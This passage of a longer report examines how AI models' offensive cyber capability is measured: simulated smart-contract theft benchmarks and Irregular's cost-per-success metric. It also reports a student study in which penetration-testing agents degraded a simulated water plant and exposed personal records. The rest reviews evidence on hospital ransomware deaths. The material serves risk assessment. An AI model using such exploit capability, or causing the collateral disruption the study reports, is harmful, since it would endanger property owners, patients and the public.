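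The two contracts show how far a simulated theft can differ from a real loss. One flaw was worth about $2,500 in the simulation, but a well-meaning hacker rescued the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The same flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when more money was available to take. A real attacker found the other flaw four days after the agents did and took about $1,000.

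The totals also depend on a few large cases. Two of the 19 contracts that the models exploited account for 92% of their combined value. Xiao and colleagues examined 48 contracts attacked since the start of 2025 and found almost no correlation between the complexity of the code and the money lost. One contract of below-average complexity lost $104 million. Losses depended mainly on how much money a contract held when it was attacked.

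Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, which introduces the firm's tests on real software and hardware, equates the hardest level a model can reach with "the level of real-world impact it could produce". The SCONE-bench finding suggests that an easy attack on a rich victim can cause larger losses than a difficult attack on a poor one. It does not refute Irregular's claim directly, because complex code is not necessarily harder to attack.

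Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts whose exploitation came to light after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all of them and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The $35 million can't be compared with the earlier $4.6 million because the contracts were different. Cheng and colleagues also estimate that the simulated revenue of Anthropic's models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before it. Because the test used only 12 contracts, exploiting one or two that hold a lot of money can greatly affect both the total and the trend.

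OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 117 smart-contract flaws, most from public auditing competitions. It scores detection by both the number of flaws an agent finds and the rewards that human auditors earned for those flaws, much as *BountyBench* does. It scores attacks by success rate instead, with 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 33.3% for GPT-5. The attacks take place on a newly created test blockchain, so the results do not show how much money an agent could have taken from the live contracts.

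### What an attack costs

Irregular prices the attacker's effort. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a low success rate can be falsely reassuring when attempts are cheap, and proposes a measure called expected cost per success:

**Expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successful attempts**

The costs are what the AI company charges to run the model. Irregular illustrates the formula with two of its challenges. On a cryptography challenge, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs and the average run cost $3.81, so the expected cost of one success was $224. On a network challenge, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs and the average run cost $40.18, so the expected cost was $965. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, since many attackers could afford those sums. When every run succeeds, the measure equals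 the average cost of a run.

The formula fits a criminal group with limited funds that can try many victims and loses little when an attempt fails. It is less useful for a state agency that wants to enter one closely watched system, because a failed attempt might alert the defenders and close off the route. The agency cares more about its chance of success on the first few attempts than about the cost of trying again.

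The result also depends on when the evaluator stops a failing run. On the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because the model stopped once it reached its goal, while failed runs could continue to the limit. A lower limit might have produced the same successes for much less money. UK AISI therefore suggests calculating the measure at several budgets to make overestimating it less likely. Real attacks could also cost more than the test indicates, since defenders may interrupt them and an unskilled attacker may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's tools.

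AI prices also change quickly. Irregular notes that solving a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests that evaluators also report how much text the model processed. It wants them to state how much they spent on challenges that no model solved, because giving up after spending $2 is much weaker evidence of safety than giving up after spending $10,000.

Irregular sells evaluations and says several leading AI developers already use its platform, so its advice that spending on evaluation should be proportional to the potential damage suits its business. The formula is simple division, and anyone with the cost and outcome of each run can check it.

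Irregular has since used the measure to compare models. Its *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.5 solved more of the firm's long attack scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same per success as GPT-5.5, or slightly more. Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price for the same amount of text. That assumption allows a comparison of the models' efficiency, but an attacker's costs would depend on the actual prices.

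*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) criticises evaluations that measure peak attacking ability with generous budgets, and proposes taking cost into account for both attacking and defending agents.

### A price, a theft and a social loss

None of the tests above measures the social loss from an attack, which is the harm to everyone it affects minus anything that anyone gains.

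A bounty is the price paid for a report of a flaw, and it depends on the programme's budget and how serious its managers think the flaw is. A clinic that relies on the software has no say in the price, which does not include what the clinic's patients would lose in an attack. The bounties in *BountyBench* also reward work that prevents harm. An agent that earns $14,000 by repairing flaws has helped defenders, so a higher total could well mean less danger.

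When a thief steals $1 million in cryptocurrency, the money moves from the owners to the thief. This harms the owners, but the loss to society consists of other things, such as the time people spend recovering from the theft or the work they cannot do in the meantime. That loss can be much smaller or much larger than the sum stolen. SCONE-bench's measure would have given the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service a score of zero, because the government paid no ransom.

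Xiao and colleagues call their $4.6 million "a concrete lower bound" for the economic harm that these capabilities could enable. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what the contracts' owners could have lost to an AI-equipped thief, provided that nobody rescued the money first. It is not a lower bound on social loss, because it doesn't subtract the thief's gain. It also doesn't measure marginal risk, because human attackers had exploited every one of these contracts without the tested agents. An agent that arrived first might have changed who got the money more than how much the owners lost.

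The cost of an attack affects how often attacks happen. If the price of a working attack fell from $100,000 to $1,000, to use Irregular's example, many more people could afford to try. But cost doesn't measure harm, since breaking into a given piece of software might cost the same whether it runs in a hospital or on a disused server. Comparing the cost with the likely revenue, as SCONE-bench does with its $109 profit figure, gives a better idea of whether criminals would bother, but it still leaves out harm to third parties, such as patients whose appointments are cancelled.

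The argument for these measures is that prices are observable. Anyone can look up a bounty or an exchange rate, whereas estimating social loss requires assumptions about who uses the software and what they would do without it. Xiao and colleagues chose smart contracts because valuing flaws in ordinary software would have required "speculative modelling" of repair costs and effects on users.

Measuring the money taken can also distinguish between models that a success rate would score the same. On one contract flaw, GPT-5 took $1.12 million in simulated theft and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 went after more of the affected funds. Xiao and colleagues argue that attackers care about how much they can take, not how many bugs they find. That is a good reason to use simulated theft when studying criminals who steal cryptocurrency, but a weaker one when studying ransomware in hospitals,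 where the victim's losses can far exceed the attacker's income.

The amounts two models steal are comparable when both attack the same contracts at the same exchange rates, and two attack costs are comparable when the evaluator uses the same tools and stopping rules. A $3,720 bounty total, a $35 million simulated theft and a $965 attack cost can't be ranked by danger, even though all three are in dollars, because they measure different things.

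### Scoring disruption directly

Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a small student project at Stanford in 2026, recorded whether systems kept working while AI agents ran penetration tests on them. In a penetration test, an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses. Four models each spent up to 30 minutes on a simulated business website and on a simulated water-treatment plant. Every 20 seconds, an automated checker tested whether the service still worked for an ordinary user and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe. The availability score was the share of these checks that the system passed.

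Claude Haiku found eight of the plant's ten known weaknesses, but the plant passed only 17% of its checks during that run. The other three models found one or two weaknesses each, and the plant passed every check during their runs. A test that counted only weaknesses found would have ranked Claude Haiku first without recording the disruption.

Availability did not measure every kind of harm. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found the most weaknesses and kept the service running throughout, but it exposed personal records 21,619 times, counting repeat views of the same record. Ho scored such exposure separately so that good availability would not hide it.

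Each model attempted each scenario only once, and Ho warns against treating the results as a ranking. The agents were also supposed to avoid causing damage, so the scores measure how carefully they worked, not how much disruption a malicious user could cause with them.

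## Deaths among patients in hospitals hit by ransomware

The best statistical evidence on whether ransomware kills patients comes from American health insurance records. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) matched those records with a list of attacked hospitals. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients*, hospitals treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack. Among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%.

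Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, did not assume she would find any deaths. She told Tradeoffs (2023), a health policy podcast, that a lot of American medical care does nothing for patients' health, so a hospital that provided slightly less of it for a week might do no harm. A 2023 draft of the paper, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces*, cites earlier research with mixed results. For example, deaths rose sharply when hospital nurses went on strike, but when senior heart specialists were away at conferences, patients received less intensive treatment and were no more likely to die.

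### The attack database and the Medicare records

American hospitals must tell the federal government about breaches of patient data, but not about attacks that only interrupt care. The researchers therefore built their own database, Tracking Healthcare Ransomware Events and Traits (THREAT). They started with the government's breach reports and proprietary data from HackNotice, a company that monitors cyber threats. As members of the team explain in Lawfare's *New Data Quantifies Ransomware Attacks on Healthcare Providers*, they then added information from news reports, press releases and the letters that organisations send to people whose data has leaked. These sources also showed whether an attack had led to cancelled appointments, diverted ambulances or computer downtime.

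The database contains 374 attacks on US healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. Most hit clinics and other organisations, but 74 hit a total of 163 hospitals, roughly 4% of US hospitals. Nearly three-quarters of the attacks on hospitals affected patient care, according to *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, by the same team.

The researchers tracked what happened to patients using claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that covers mainly Americans aged 65 and over. Traditional fee-for-service Medicare pays hospitals for the treatment they provide, so each stay produces a claim. The claim shows when the patient arrived and left, what treatment they received, and whether they left alive. A separate Medicare file gives the date of death for patients who died later. Every hospital submits claims in the same format, so the researchers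 didn't need attacked hospitals to report their own mistakes.

### Why unpredictable timing helps

Simply comparing attacked hospitals with others would be misleading, because the attacked hospitals are not a representative sample. In the appendix to the published paper, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay show that these hospitals were larger and more likely to have a maternity unit. In 2019, an ordinary year, 3.1% of their Medicare patients died in hospital, against 2.6% at other hospitals in the same states but different regions. Anyone who compared the two groups during an attack might mistake this existing gap for an effect of the ransomware.

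Researchers can get around this problem if attacks are unpredictable. Neprash got the idea from an earlier episode of the podcast, in which a ransom negotiator described how hard it was to predict where attackers would strike next. A hospital that doesn't expect an attack can't send patients elsewhere or bring in extra staff beforehand. Its patients that day should therefore resemble those on any other day, so a sudden change in their death rate is probably due to the attack. Economists call this a natural experiment because the attacks happen roughly as if a researcher had assigned them at random.

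The researchers tested whether ten measures of a hospital in one week, including admissions, revenue, the mix of patients and the death rate, predicted an attack in the next. None was a statistically significant predictor. The timing may still not have been random, because a test on about 150 hospitals could miss a weak pattern. The ransom negotiator also told Tradeoffs that unusually many cases come in on Fridays. Hospitals often have fewer staff at weekends, so the researchers adjusted their estimates of deaths for the day of the week as well as the month and year.

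They also compared the victims with two groups of hospitals that were not under attack, to estimate what would have happened anyway. The first group was made up of similar hospitals in the same state but in a different hospital referral region, an area whose patients tend to use the same major hospitals for specialist care. They left out the victim's own region because neighbours that took in its patients could have distorted the comparison, although the researchers found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. The second group was made up of hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. These hospitals share whatever makes a hospital attractive or vulnerable to attackers, so they are in some ways a closer match. However, most of the attacks came in 2020 and 2021, so hospitals attacked later had fewer future victims to be compared with.

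### The fall in patient numbers

Neprash and colleagues measured the drop in patients with an event study, a method that lines up events from different dates so that researchers can average their effects. They counted the first week of each attack as week zero, whether it fell in 2017 or 2021, and followed each hospital from five weeks before the attack to four weeks after. They compared it with hospitals that were not under attack in the same calendar weeks, which removes the effect of changes common to all the hospitals, such as waves of Covid-19.

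Emergency visits, overnight admissions and outpatient appointments fell by 17% to 24% and recovered within three weeks. According to the draft by McGlave and colleagues, ambulance arrivals fell by 26.2% in the first week, and outpatient revenue from imaging fell by 44.1%. Medicare revenue as a whole fell by more than patient numbers did, which suggests that hospitals also did less for the patients they treated. But a hospital working on paper may fail to bill for some of its work, which would make the fall in care look larger than it was.

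Other research supports this result. *Drop in ED visits, admissions seen in hospitals targeted by ransomware* (Gotkine, 2024) reports that Rahi Abouk and David Powell also found temporary falls in emergency visits and admissions in a study of disruptive attacks in California between 2014 and 2020. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack* (2024) used the THREAT database and found that admissions fell by 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones. But rural hospitals' patients were four to seven times further from the nearest hospital that was not under attack. A similar fall in admissions could therefore do more harm in rural areas, where a patient with a heart attack might have to travel much further.

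### Estimating the rise in deaths

Deaths are harder to study when the number of patients falls. If ambulances take the most urgent cases elsewhere, the patients who still arrive may be healthier than usual, and the death rate could fall even if care got worse. The draft found some evidence of this, as the share of admissions for heart attacks, strokes and sepsis fell by 1.71 percentage points in the first week. The researchers therefore based their main estimate on patients who were already in hospital when the attack was discovered. Hospitals had admitted these patients under normal conditions, so the attack could not have affected which patients were in the group.

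Neprash gave the example of two patients, Jose and Gabriel, who enter the same hospital at about the same time. Jose goes home before a ransomware attack, but Gabriel is still there when it begins. Gabriel's doctors may lose access to his records, including the list of his allergies, or have to cancel his operation.

Gabriel was probably sicker than Jose to begin with, because people who recover quickly go home sooner. The published appendix includes figures for the matched comparison hospitals, which were not attacked. Before any adjustment for health, patients who were still in those hospitals on the relevant date were about 2.8 percentage points more likely to die there than patients who had already left. Researchers who studied only the attacked hospitals would have attributed that difference to ransomware.

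To remove it, the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They calculated the gap between patients like Gabriel and patients like Jose at the attacked hospitals, then subtracted the same gap at the comparison hospitals:

**Effect of the attack = (death rate of patients still in hospital − death rate of patients already discharged) at attacked hospitals − the same difference at comparison hospitals**

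The method assumes that, without the attack, the gap would have been the same at both sets of hospitals. Nobody can observe that directly, but if the assumption were badly wrong, the estimate would probably depend on which patients the researchers compared and how. The estimate did not change much. With the matched hospitals as the comparison group, it was 1.18 percentage points before adjustment for patients' characteristics and 1.27 points after adjustment for age, sex, race, chronic illness and type of treatment.

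### Percentage points and percentages

In the sample that includes the matched hospitals, 3.74% of patients died in hospital. A rise of 1.27 percentage points brings the rate to about 5%, which is a relative increase of 34%, or roughly one extra death for every 80 patients. With future victims as the comparison group, the rise was 1.40 points on a rate of 3.64%, or 38%.

The 38% relative increase shows that the attack considerably raised a patient's risk of death, and the increase in percentage points shows how many people that affected. A headline that gives only the 38% could make readers think that more than a third of patients died.

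The range of 34% to 38% shows only the difference between the two comparison groups, and the statistical uncertainty is much wider. The estimated increase of 1.27 percentage points has a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points. The data are good evidence that deaths in hospital rose, but they are consistent with anything from a modest increase to one of more than 50%.

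The estimates grew between the draft and the published paper:

| Version | Comparison hospitals | Rise in percentage points | Usual death rate | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft | Same state, different region | 0.77 | 3.72% | 20.7% |
| 2023 draft | Attacked at least five weeks later | 1.23 | 3.38% | 36.0% |
| Published 2026 | Matched hospitals, same state, different region | 1.27 | 3.74% | 34% |
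| Published 2026 | Attacked at least five weeks later | 1.40 | 3.64% | 38% |

The largest change was in the comparison with hospitals in the same state. The draft used all the eligible hospitals there, including many small rural ones, while the published version uses only those that resemble the victims. This probably explains at least part of the increase. The draft's estimate of 0.77 points was only marginally significant, since a result that large would occur by chance 7% of the time if attacks had no effect. Both published estimates are significant at the 1% level.

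To check whether one very large attack had produced the whole result, the researchers repeated the analysis without the two biggest, on Universal Health Services and Hackensack. The estimated increase was slightly smaller, at 1.15 points against the matched hospitals and 1.26 against future victims. The smaller sample made both estimates less certain, and the first was significant only at the 10% level.

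The claims do not show why the extra patients died. Crowding seems an unlikely cause, since the draft found that attacked hospitals had fewer patients than usual and about as many clinicians. The loss of records, scans and laboratory results is a more plausible cause. The team's paper on hospital characteristics gives the example of harmful drug reactions, which may become more common when staff cannot check a patient's record.

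### Severe attacks and Black patients

If ransomware caused the deaths, attacks that disrupted care more should have killed more people. McGlave and colleagues tested this in the 2023 draft using only the 31 attacks where news coverage mentioned diverted ambulances or delays to scheduled care. Among patients already in the hospital when it was attacked, in-hospital mortality rose by 1.28 to 1.87 percentage points, a relative increase of 35.9% to 55.3%. Both figures are higher than those for all attacks, but they are uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance. News coverage is also an imperfect guide to severity, because journalists may overlook a badly disrupted hospital in a remote area.

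The rise was greater still among Black patients, at 2.20 to 2.27 percentage points, or 61.8% to 73.0%. The draft relates this to earlier research, which found that Black patients' health suffered more than white patients' when hospitals were short of staff or beds. Some of those studies attribute the difference to biases in doctors' decisions and in how hospitals allocate resources, which may get worse when staff are under pressure. The Medicare claims cannot show whether that happened during ransomware attacks.

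In the draft, the in-hospital death rate among people who arrived during the first week of an attack rose by 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points. When the comparison is with hospitals attacked later, that is less than half the increase among patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began. The smaller increase doesn't necessarily mean that new arrivals received better care, because hospitals may have sent the most seriously ill patients elsewhere.

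### Deaths within 30 days

In the draft, the researchers also measured deaths within 30 days, which include people who died after leaving hospital, and found no similar rise, including for severe attacks and for Black patients. This complicates any count of lives lost. The abstract and appendix of the published paper give no estimate of the effect on 30-day mortality, so they don't show whether this finding changed.

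If the finding is correct, some attacks may have changed when or where people died without adding to the number who died within 30 days. In a normal week, a very ill patient might have gone home or to a hospice and died there. If the attack delayed that discharge, the patient would die in hospital, which would raise the in-hospital death rate but not the 30-day rate. An attack could also cause someone who had little time left to die a week or two earlier.

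But the draft's 30-day estimates are too imprecise to show that this happened. They are increases of 0.17 and 0.29 percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals that run from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of more than one point. Those intervals include the draft's estimates for deaths in hospital. So even if every extra death in hospital was one that would not otherwise have occurred that month, the 30-day figures might not have shown it. More people die within 30 days than in hospital, for many reasons unrelated to the attack, which makes a small effect harder to detect.

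Counting only deaths in hospital can also understate the harm. If an attacked hospital transfers a patient who then dies elsewhere, the first hospital's claim records the patient as having left alive. Deaths within 30 days would include that patient, so they are a better basis for counting lives lost if a study has enough patients to measure them precisely.

An earlier working version of the analysis estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, according to Paubox, an email security company. SecureWorld (2024) gives the same range and notes that the total for patients of all ages is probably higher. The estimate predates the published results, and it counts as lives lost only if the patients who died in hospital would otherwise have survived for a meaningful time.

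The relative increase of more than a third amounts to only dozens of deaths because a small share of hospitals were attacked, and only some of their patients were already in the hospital when the attack began. Even if a single incident had caused all of these deaths, they might not have reached SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### WannaCry and the NHS

An earlier British study found no rise in deaths. WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between computers, reached England's National Health Service (NHS) on 12 May 2017. It locked 34 hospital trusts out of their systems and disrupted another 46, some of which had disconnected their computers as a precaution. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used national hospital records to compare the infected trusts with the others.

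The infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients a day than expected that week and cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. Across the NHS, at least 139 people with suspected cancer had urgent appointments cancelled. Yet the number of deaths did not differ significantly between infected and uninfected trusts, or between that week and a normal week.

Ghafur and colleagues counted only deaths in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. The American study looked at patients already admitted to hospital, so the two results do not contradict each other. Five of the infected trusts also diverted ambulances. If a patient died after a longer journey to another hospital, the death would not have been included in the infected trust's count.

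Deaths in A&E are also rare, averaging 0.3 per trust per day. The estimated difference between infected and uninfected trusts was zero, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 fewer deaths per day to 0.1 more. An extra 0.1 would be an increase of about a third, similar to the one in the American study. The British data are too sparse to rule out an effect of that size, and the researchers call mortality "a crude measure of patient harm".

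WannaCry was also milder than many hospital attacks. On the evening of the first day, a researcher found a way to stop it spreading, and admissions fell much less at the infected trusts than at the American hospitals. Hospitals may have moved senior staff to emergency care, as they seem to have done during the junior doctors' strikes of 2016. An earlier study also found no rise in deaths linked to those strikes.

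Another analysis of the NHS, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, found instead that trusts affected by WannaCry had a higher standardised mortality index for 2017, a measure of deaths that allows for differences between hospitals' patients. This is weak evidence that the attack killed anyone, because WannaCry disrupted hospitals for about a week, which is a short time to change a figure for a whole year. Trusts with outdated computers may also have had other problems that raised both their death rates and their chances of infection. The American researchers' comparison of patients just before and during an attack accounts for such differences between hospitals much better.

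### Attacks and harms that nobody recorded

The American results apply most directly to older people. Younger patients are less likely to die in hospital, so the same relative increase would mean fewer deaths among them, and the relative increase itself might differ. Because the study uses Medicare claims, it cannot show what happens to children or women in labour, even though the attacked hospitals were more likely than others to have maternity units. The claims also leave out people who receive their Medicare benefits through private plans.

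The data stop at the end of 2021, and Neprash called this gap a priority for further research. Hospitals may have improved their backups since then, and attackers have changed their methods. The attacks in the study also predate the AI agents that criminals began using in 2025. The results help to show how much harm follows when ransomware gets into a hospital, whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack.

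The database probably undercounts attacks because of gaps in the reporting rules (Gerbis, 2023, *Hospital ransomware attacks have doubled since 2016*). This could make the estimated effect on mortality too high or too low. If the missing attacks were mostly mild, the average attack is less deadly than the study suggests. If some of the comparison hospitals suffered undisclosed attacks, those attacks would raise the comparison death rate and make the estimated effect too low. In either case, the estimate of total deaths would be too low unless the missing attacks did no harm.

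In November 2026, the Health Management Academy, a US organisation for hospital executives, published a list of 65 cyberattacks that had disrupted care between January 2022 and the end of September 2026 (Van Alstin, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*). Hospitals went back to paper in 58 of them, postponed operations, treatments or appointments in 28, and diverted ambulances in 26. Some of the 65 do not appear in the government's breach database. The Academy estimates that the database lacks as many as one in five cyberattacks on hospitals and other care providers, even after allowing a year for investigations.

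The Academy's list is incomplete too, because it includes only attacks whose effects on care became public. It also leaves out attacks on suppliers, so it would exclude an American equivalent of the attack on Synnovis, the London blood-testing company. It counts each attack once, although the largest took electronic records offline at about 140 hospitals.

The Academy counted 11 disruptive attacks on hospitals in 2022, 21 in 2023, 13 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and eight in the first nine months of 2026. These totals show no upward trend as AI models became better at hacking, although a lasting change would be hard to see in numbers this small. Reported data breaches in healthcare, by contrast, rose for a third year running in 2025, to 776. The American Hospital Association (2026) cites an FBI figure of 460 ransomware attacks on the health sector in 2025, compared with the Academy's 12. These sources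 cover different organisations and kinds of incident, so the ratio between the two figures means little, but the number of breaches is clearly a poor guide to how often patients lose care.

Research on deaths has grown more slowly than the number of attacks. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, searched five databases for studies published up to July 2026. They found 59 studies from 13 countries that described effects on patients, but could not combine the results into a single estimate because some studies measured survival after cardiac arrest, others counted cancelled appointments, and others only recorded what staff remembered. *Hacked to Pieces* therefore remains unusual in estimating deaths across many attacks.

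Straw and colleagues listed 132 distinct harms from the studies and another 184 from Reddit posts. In their list, the patients most at risk are those who need treatment within minutes or hours, such as people with strokes or major injuries, and those who depend on digital equipment and can deteriorate quickly without it, such as cancer patients whose radiotherapy machines stop working. The published studies mostly described harms in emergency medicine, general surgery and cancer care, while Reddit posts more often described harms in psychiatry, neurology and maternity care. A clinician on the team read each post for relevance, but nobody could check the anonymous accounts against medical records, and the number of posts does not show how often a harm occurs.

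The review also suggests why hospitals' incident reports may miss deaths. Staff may be under pressure to keep quiet or may not know whom to tell. Harm-reporting systems are often electronic, so an attack can disable them just when patients are most at risk.

Neprash is now leading a $2.4 million study of the long-term effects of ransomware on rural hospitals and hospitals that serve many poor patients. According to McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*, the team will again combine the THREAT database with national Medicare data. It will also survey doctors who have worked through an attack, asking what helped them keep treating patients safely.

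## The 2021 San Diego attack and its effect on neighbouring hospitals

On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit one of the four large hospital groups in San Diego County, California. The group's four hospitals accounted for about a quarter of the county's inpatients, and they lost the use of their electronic records and other systems for a month. A second group had two hospitals, each less than a mile from one of the attacked hospitals. Its computers kept working, but its emergency departments became much busier. Researchers at the University of California San Diego studied the spillover at these two hospitals.

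### How ambulance diversion spreads the strain

In ambulance diversion, an emergency department tells ambulance crews to take patients to other hospitals. Hospitals do this when they are overcrowded, and often when a cyberattack has disabled their computers. It can be the safest choice for a patient with a suspected stroke, who needs a brain scan that the nearest hospital may be unable to carry out or read.

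Diversion creates problems for other people, though. The patient's journey takes longer, and so the ambulance takes longer to become free for the next call. The receiving hospital has more patients for the same number of staff, rooms and scanners. Some of these patients need a ward bed, and if the wards are full they wait in the emergency department, taking up space needed for new arrivals. The waiting room fills, and some people give up and go home. If the crowding gets bad enough, the second hospital may also ask ambulances to go elsewhere, which passes the problem to a third.

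### Two emergency departments in May 2021

In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (2023), Dameff and colleagues compared 19,857 visits to the two emergency departments that were not attacked, over three four-week periods. There were 6,114 visits before the attack, 7,039 during the attack and recovery, and 6,704 afterwards. Each period included every day of the week four times, so an uneven number of weekends cannot explain the differences.

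The table compares the first two periods. All the changes in it were statistically significant.

| Measure | Before (3–30 April) | During (1–28 May) |
|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Patients who left against medical advice | 107 | 161 |
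| Median time in the department, for patients later admitted | 614 minutes | 822 minutes |
| Stroke alerts | 59 | 102 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

Ambulance arrivals rose by 35% and total visits by 15%. About two-thirds of the extra visits came by ambulance, as one would expect if diversion was the main reason for the increase.

Delays grew faster than the number of patients. The typical time in the waiting room rose by almost half, and the number of people who left without seeing a clinician more than doubled. Patients who needed admission typically spent nearly 14 hours in the emergency department, up from about ten. The number of daily visits also varied more, with the standard deviation nearly doubling from 19 to 35, so the worst days were much busier than the average day.

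The study does not show what happened to the 360 people who left without being seen. Some probably had minor complaints and recovered at home, while others may have needed treatment. A count of cancelled appointments at the attacked hospitals would not include any of them.

Strokes are a better test of whether the strain was dangerous, because brain tissue dies while a patient waits. A stroke alert summons a specialist team to a patient with a suspected stroke. Alerts rose during the attack, and doctors confirmed a larger share of them as strokes (46%) than before it (37%), so the rise was not just a sign of nervous staff. The two hospitals treated about twice as many stroke patients as usual while their emergency departments were unusually full.

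Even so, Dameff and colleagues do not list a delay in stroke treatment among the significant changes in their abstract. Emergency staff are trained to put the most urgent patients first, so the departments may have protected those patients while others waited longer. But 47 strokes are too few to rule out a modest delay. Hospitals also usually time stroke treatment from the patient's arrival, so this measure would not include extra minutes in the ambulance.

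The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. Visits averaged 239 a day in the four weeks after the attack, well above the 218 of the weeks before it. Patients may have been slow to return to the attacked hospitals, or emergency visits may have been rising anyway, since California was lifting its pandemic restrictions that spring. In the second case, the before-and-after comparison attributes too much of the rise to ransomware. But a general increase would not explain why ambulance arrivals grew so much faster than other visits or why strokes doubled.

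Dameff and colleagues conclude that a cyberattack on a hospital should count as a "regional disaster". The figures support region-wide planning for such attacks, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm patients suffered, because most of them measure crowding and delay.

### Seventy-eight cardiac arrests

A second study, *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024), examined patient outcomes in 78 cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals over the same three periods. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and brain damage begins within minutes. Some of the arrests happened before the patient reached hospital, and others happened after the patient had been admitted.

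The main result is that the share of the first group who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it, then returned to about 42% afterwards. Good brain function here is a score of 1 or 2 on a standard scale, which roughly means that the person can live independently. The table gives the numbers of patients behind those percentages.

| | Before | During | After |
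|---|---|---|---|
| **Arrests outside hospital** | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Heart restarted | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| Survived to leave hospital | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Survived with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Arrests in hospital** | 11 | 16 | 7 |
| Heart restarted | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Survived to leave hospital | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Survived with good brain function | 4 | 1 | 4 |

In an article about its Center for Healthcare Cybersecurity, UC San Diego says the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest with a good neurological outcome fell "by a factor of 10". The article does not give the counts, and the result for arrests outside hospital rests on ten good outcomes across all three periods. One more good outcome among the 22 patients during the attack would have made the rate for that period 9%, and one fewer among the ten patients before the attack would have made the earlier rate 30%.

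The result is still hard to dismiss as pure luck. The rate fell when the attack began and recovered afterwards, and both changes were statistically significant. Pham and colleagues also had better evidence that the number of cardiac arrests was unusual. They used about four years of earlier records to forecast that the hospitals would see 27 arrests in May 2021, with a plausible range of 17 to 37. The hospitals saw 41. Nearly all of the excess came from arrests outside hospital, which numbered 24 against a forecast of 12.

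Cardiac arrests did not clearly increase across the county. Ambulance crews attended 225 before the attack and 258 during it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the extra patients at the two hospitals were therefore probably people whom ambulances would normally have taken to the attacked group's hospitals.

The fall in the survival rate is difficult to interpret. The number of people who survived an arrest outside hospital barely changed, at four before the attack, four during it and five after, but twelve more patients arrived during the attack than before it. If those twelve had longer journeys, some of them may have died because of diversion. But if they were already sicker, the survival rate would have fallen even with the usual care for every patient.

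There are some signs that the patients differed between periods. Before the attack, a third of the cardiac arrest patients had a heart rhythm that doctors can treat with an electric shock, and such patients are generally more likely to survive. The share was 21% during the attack and 47% afterwards. Patients were also younger after the attack, with an average age of 55, compared with 62 during it. Neither difference was statistically significant, but in a study this small, even differences large enough to matter would not be. Comparing average outcomes before and after the attack cannot show whether they changed because of the care or because the patients were different.

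Pham and colleagues did not have full data on how long the ambulance journeys took, how long each heart had stopped, whether anyone saw the person collapse, or whether a bystander gave chest compressions, all of which can affect survival. They suggest that diversion delayed advanced treatment, but describe this explanation as speculative. They cite earlier research on marathons, which linked disrupted ambulance routes to longer journeys and more deaths within 30 days.

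Their other suggestion is that staff had too many patients. Intensive care held an average of 77 patients during the attack, up from about 67, and 25 admitted patients were waiting in the emergency departments for a bed, up from 14 or 15. The results for cardiac arrests inside the hospital fit this explanation better than the one about ambulances. Only one of the 16 patients who had an arrest there during the attack survived with good brain function, compared with four of 11 before and four of seven afterwards. A longer ambulance journey could have affected some of these patients earlier in their illness, but it could not have delayed the response when their hearts stopped. The numbers are again so small that chance is a serious possibility.

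Pham and colleagues also report that arrests per 1,000 admissions did not change significantly, and infer that arrests and patient numbers rose in proportion. That inference looks wrong, because arrests rose by 81% while the average number of patients in the hospitals rose by 4%. More likely, the daily arrest rate varied too much for the test to detect a real increase.

### What larger studies found at neighbouring hospitals

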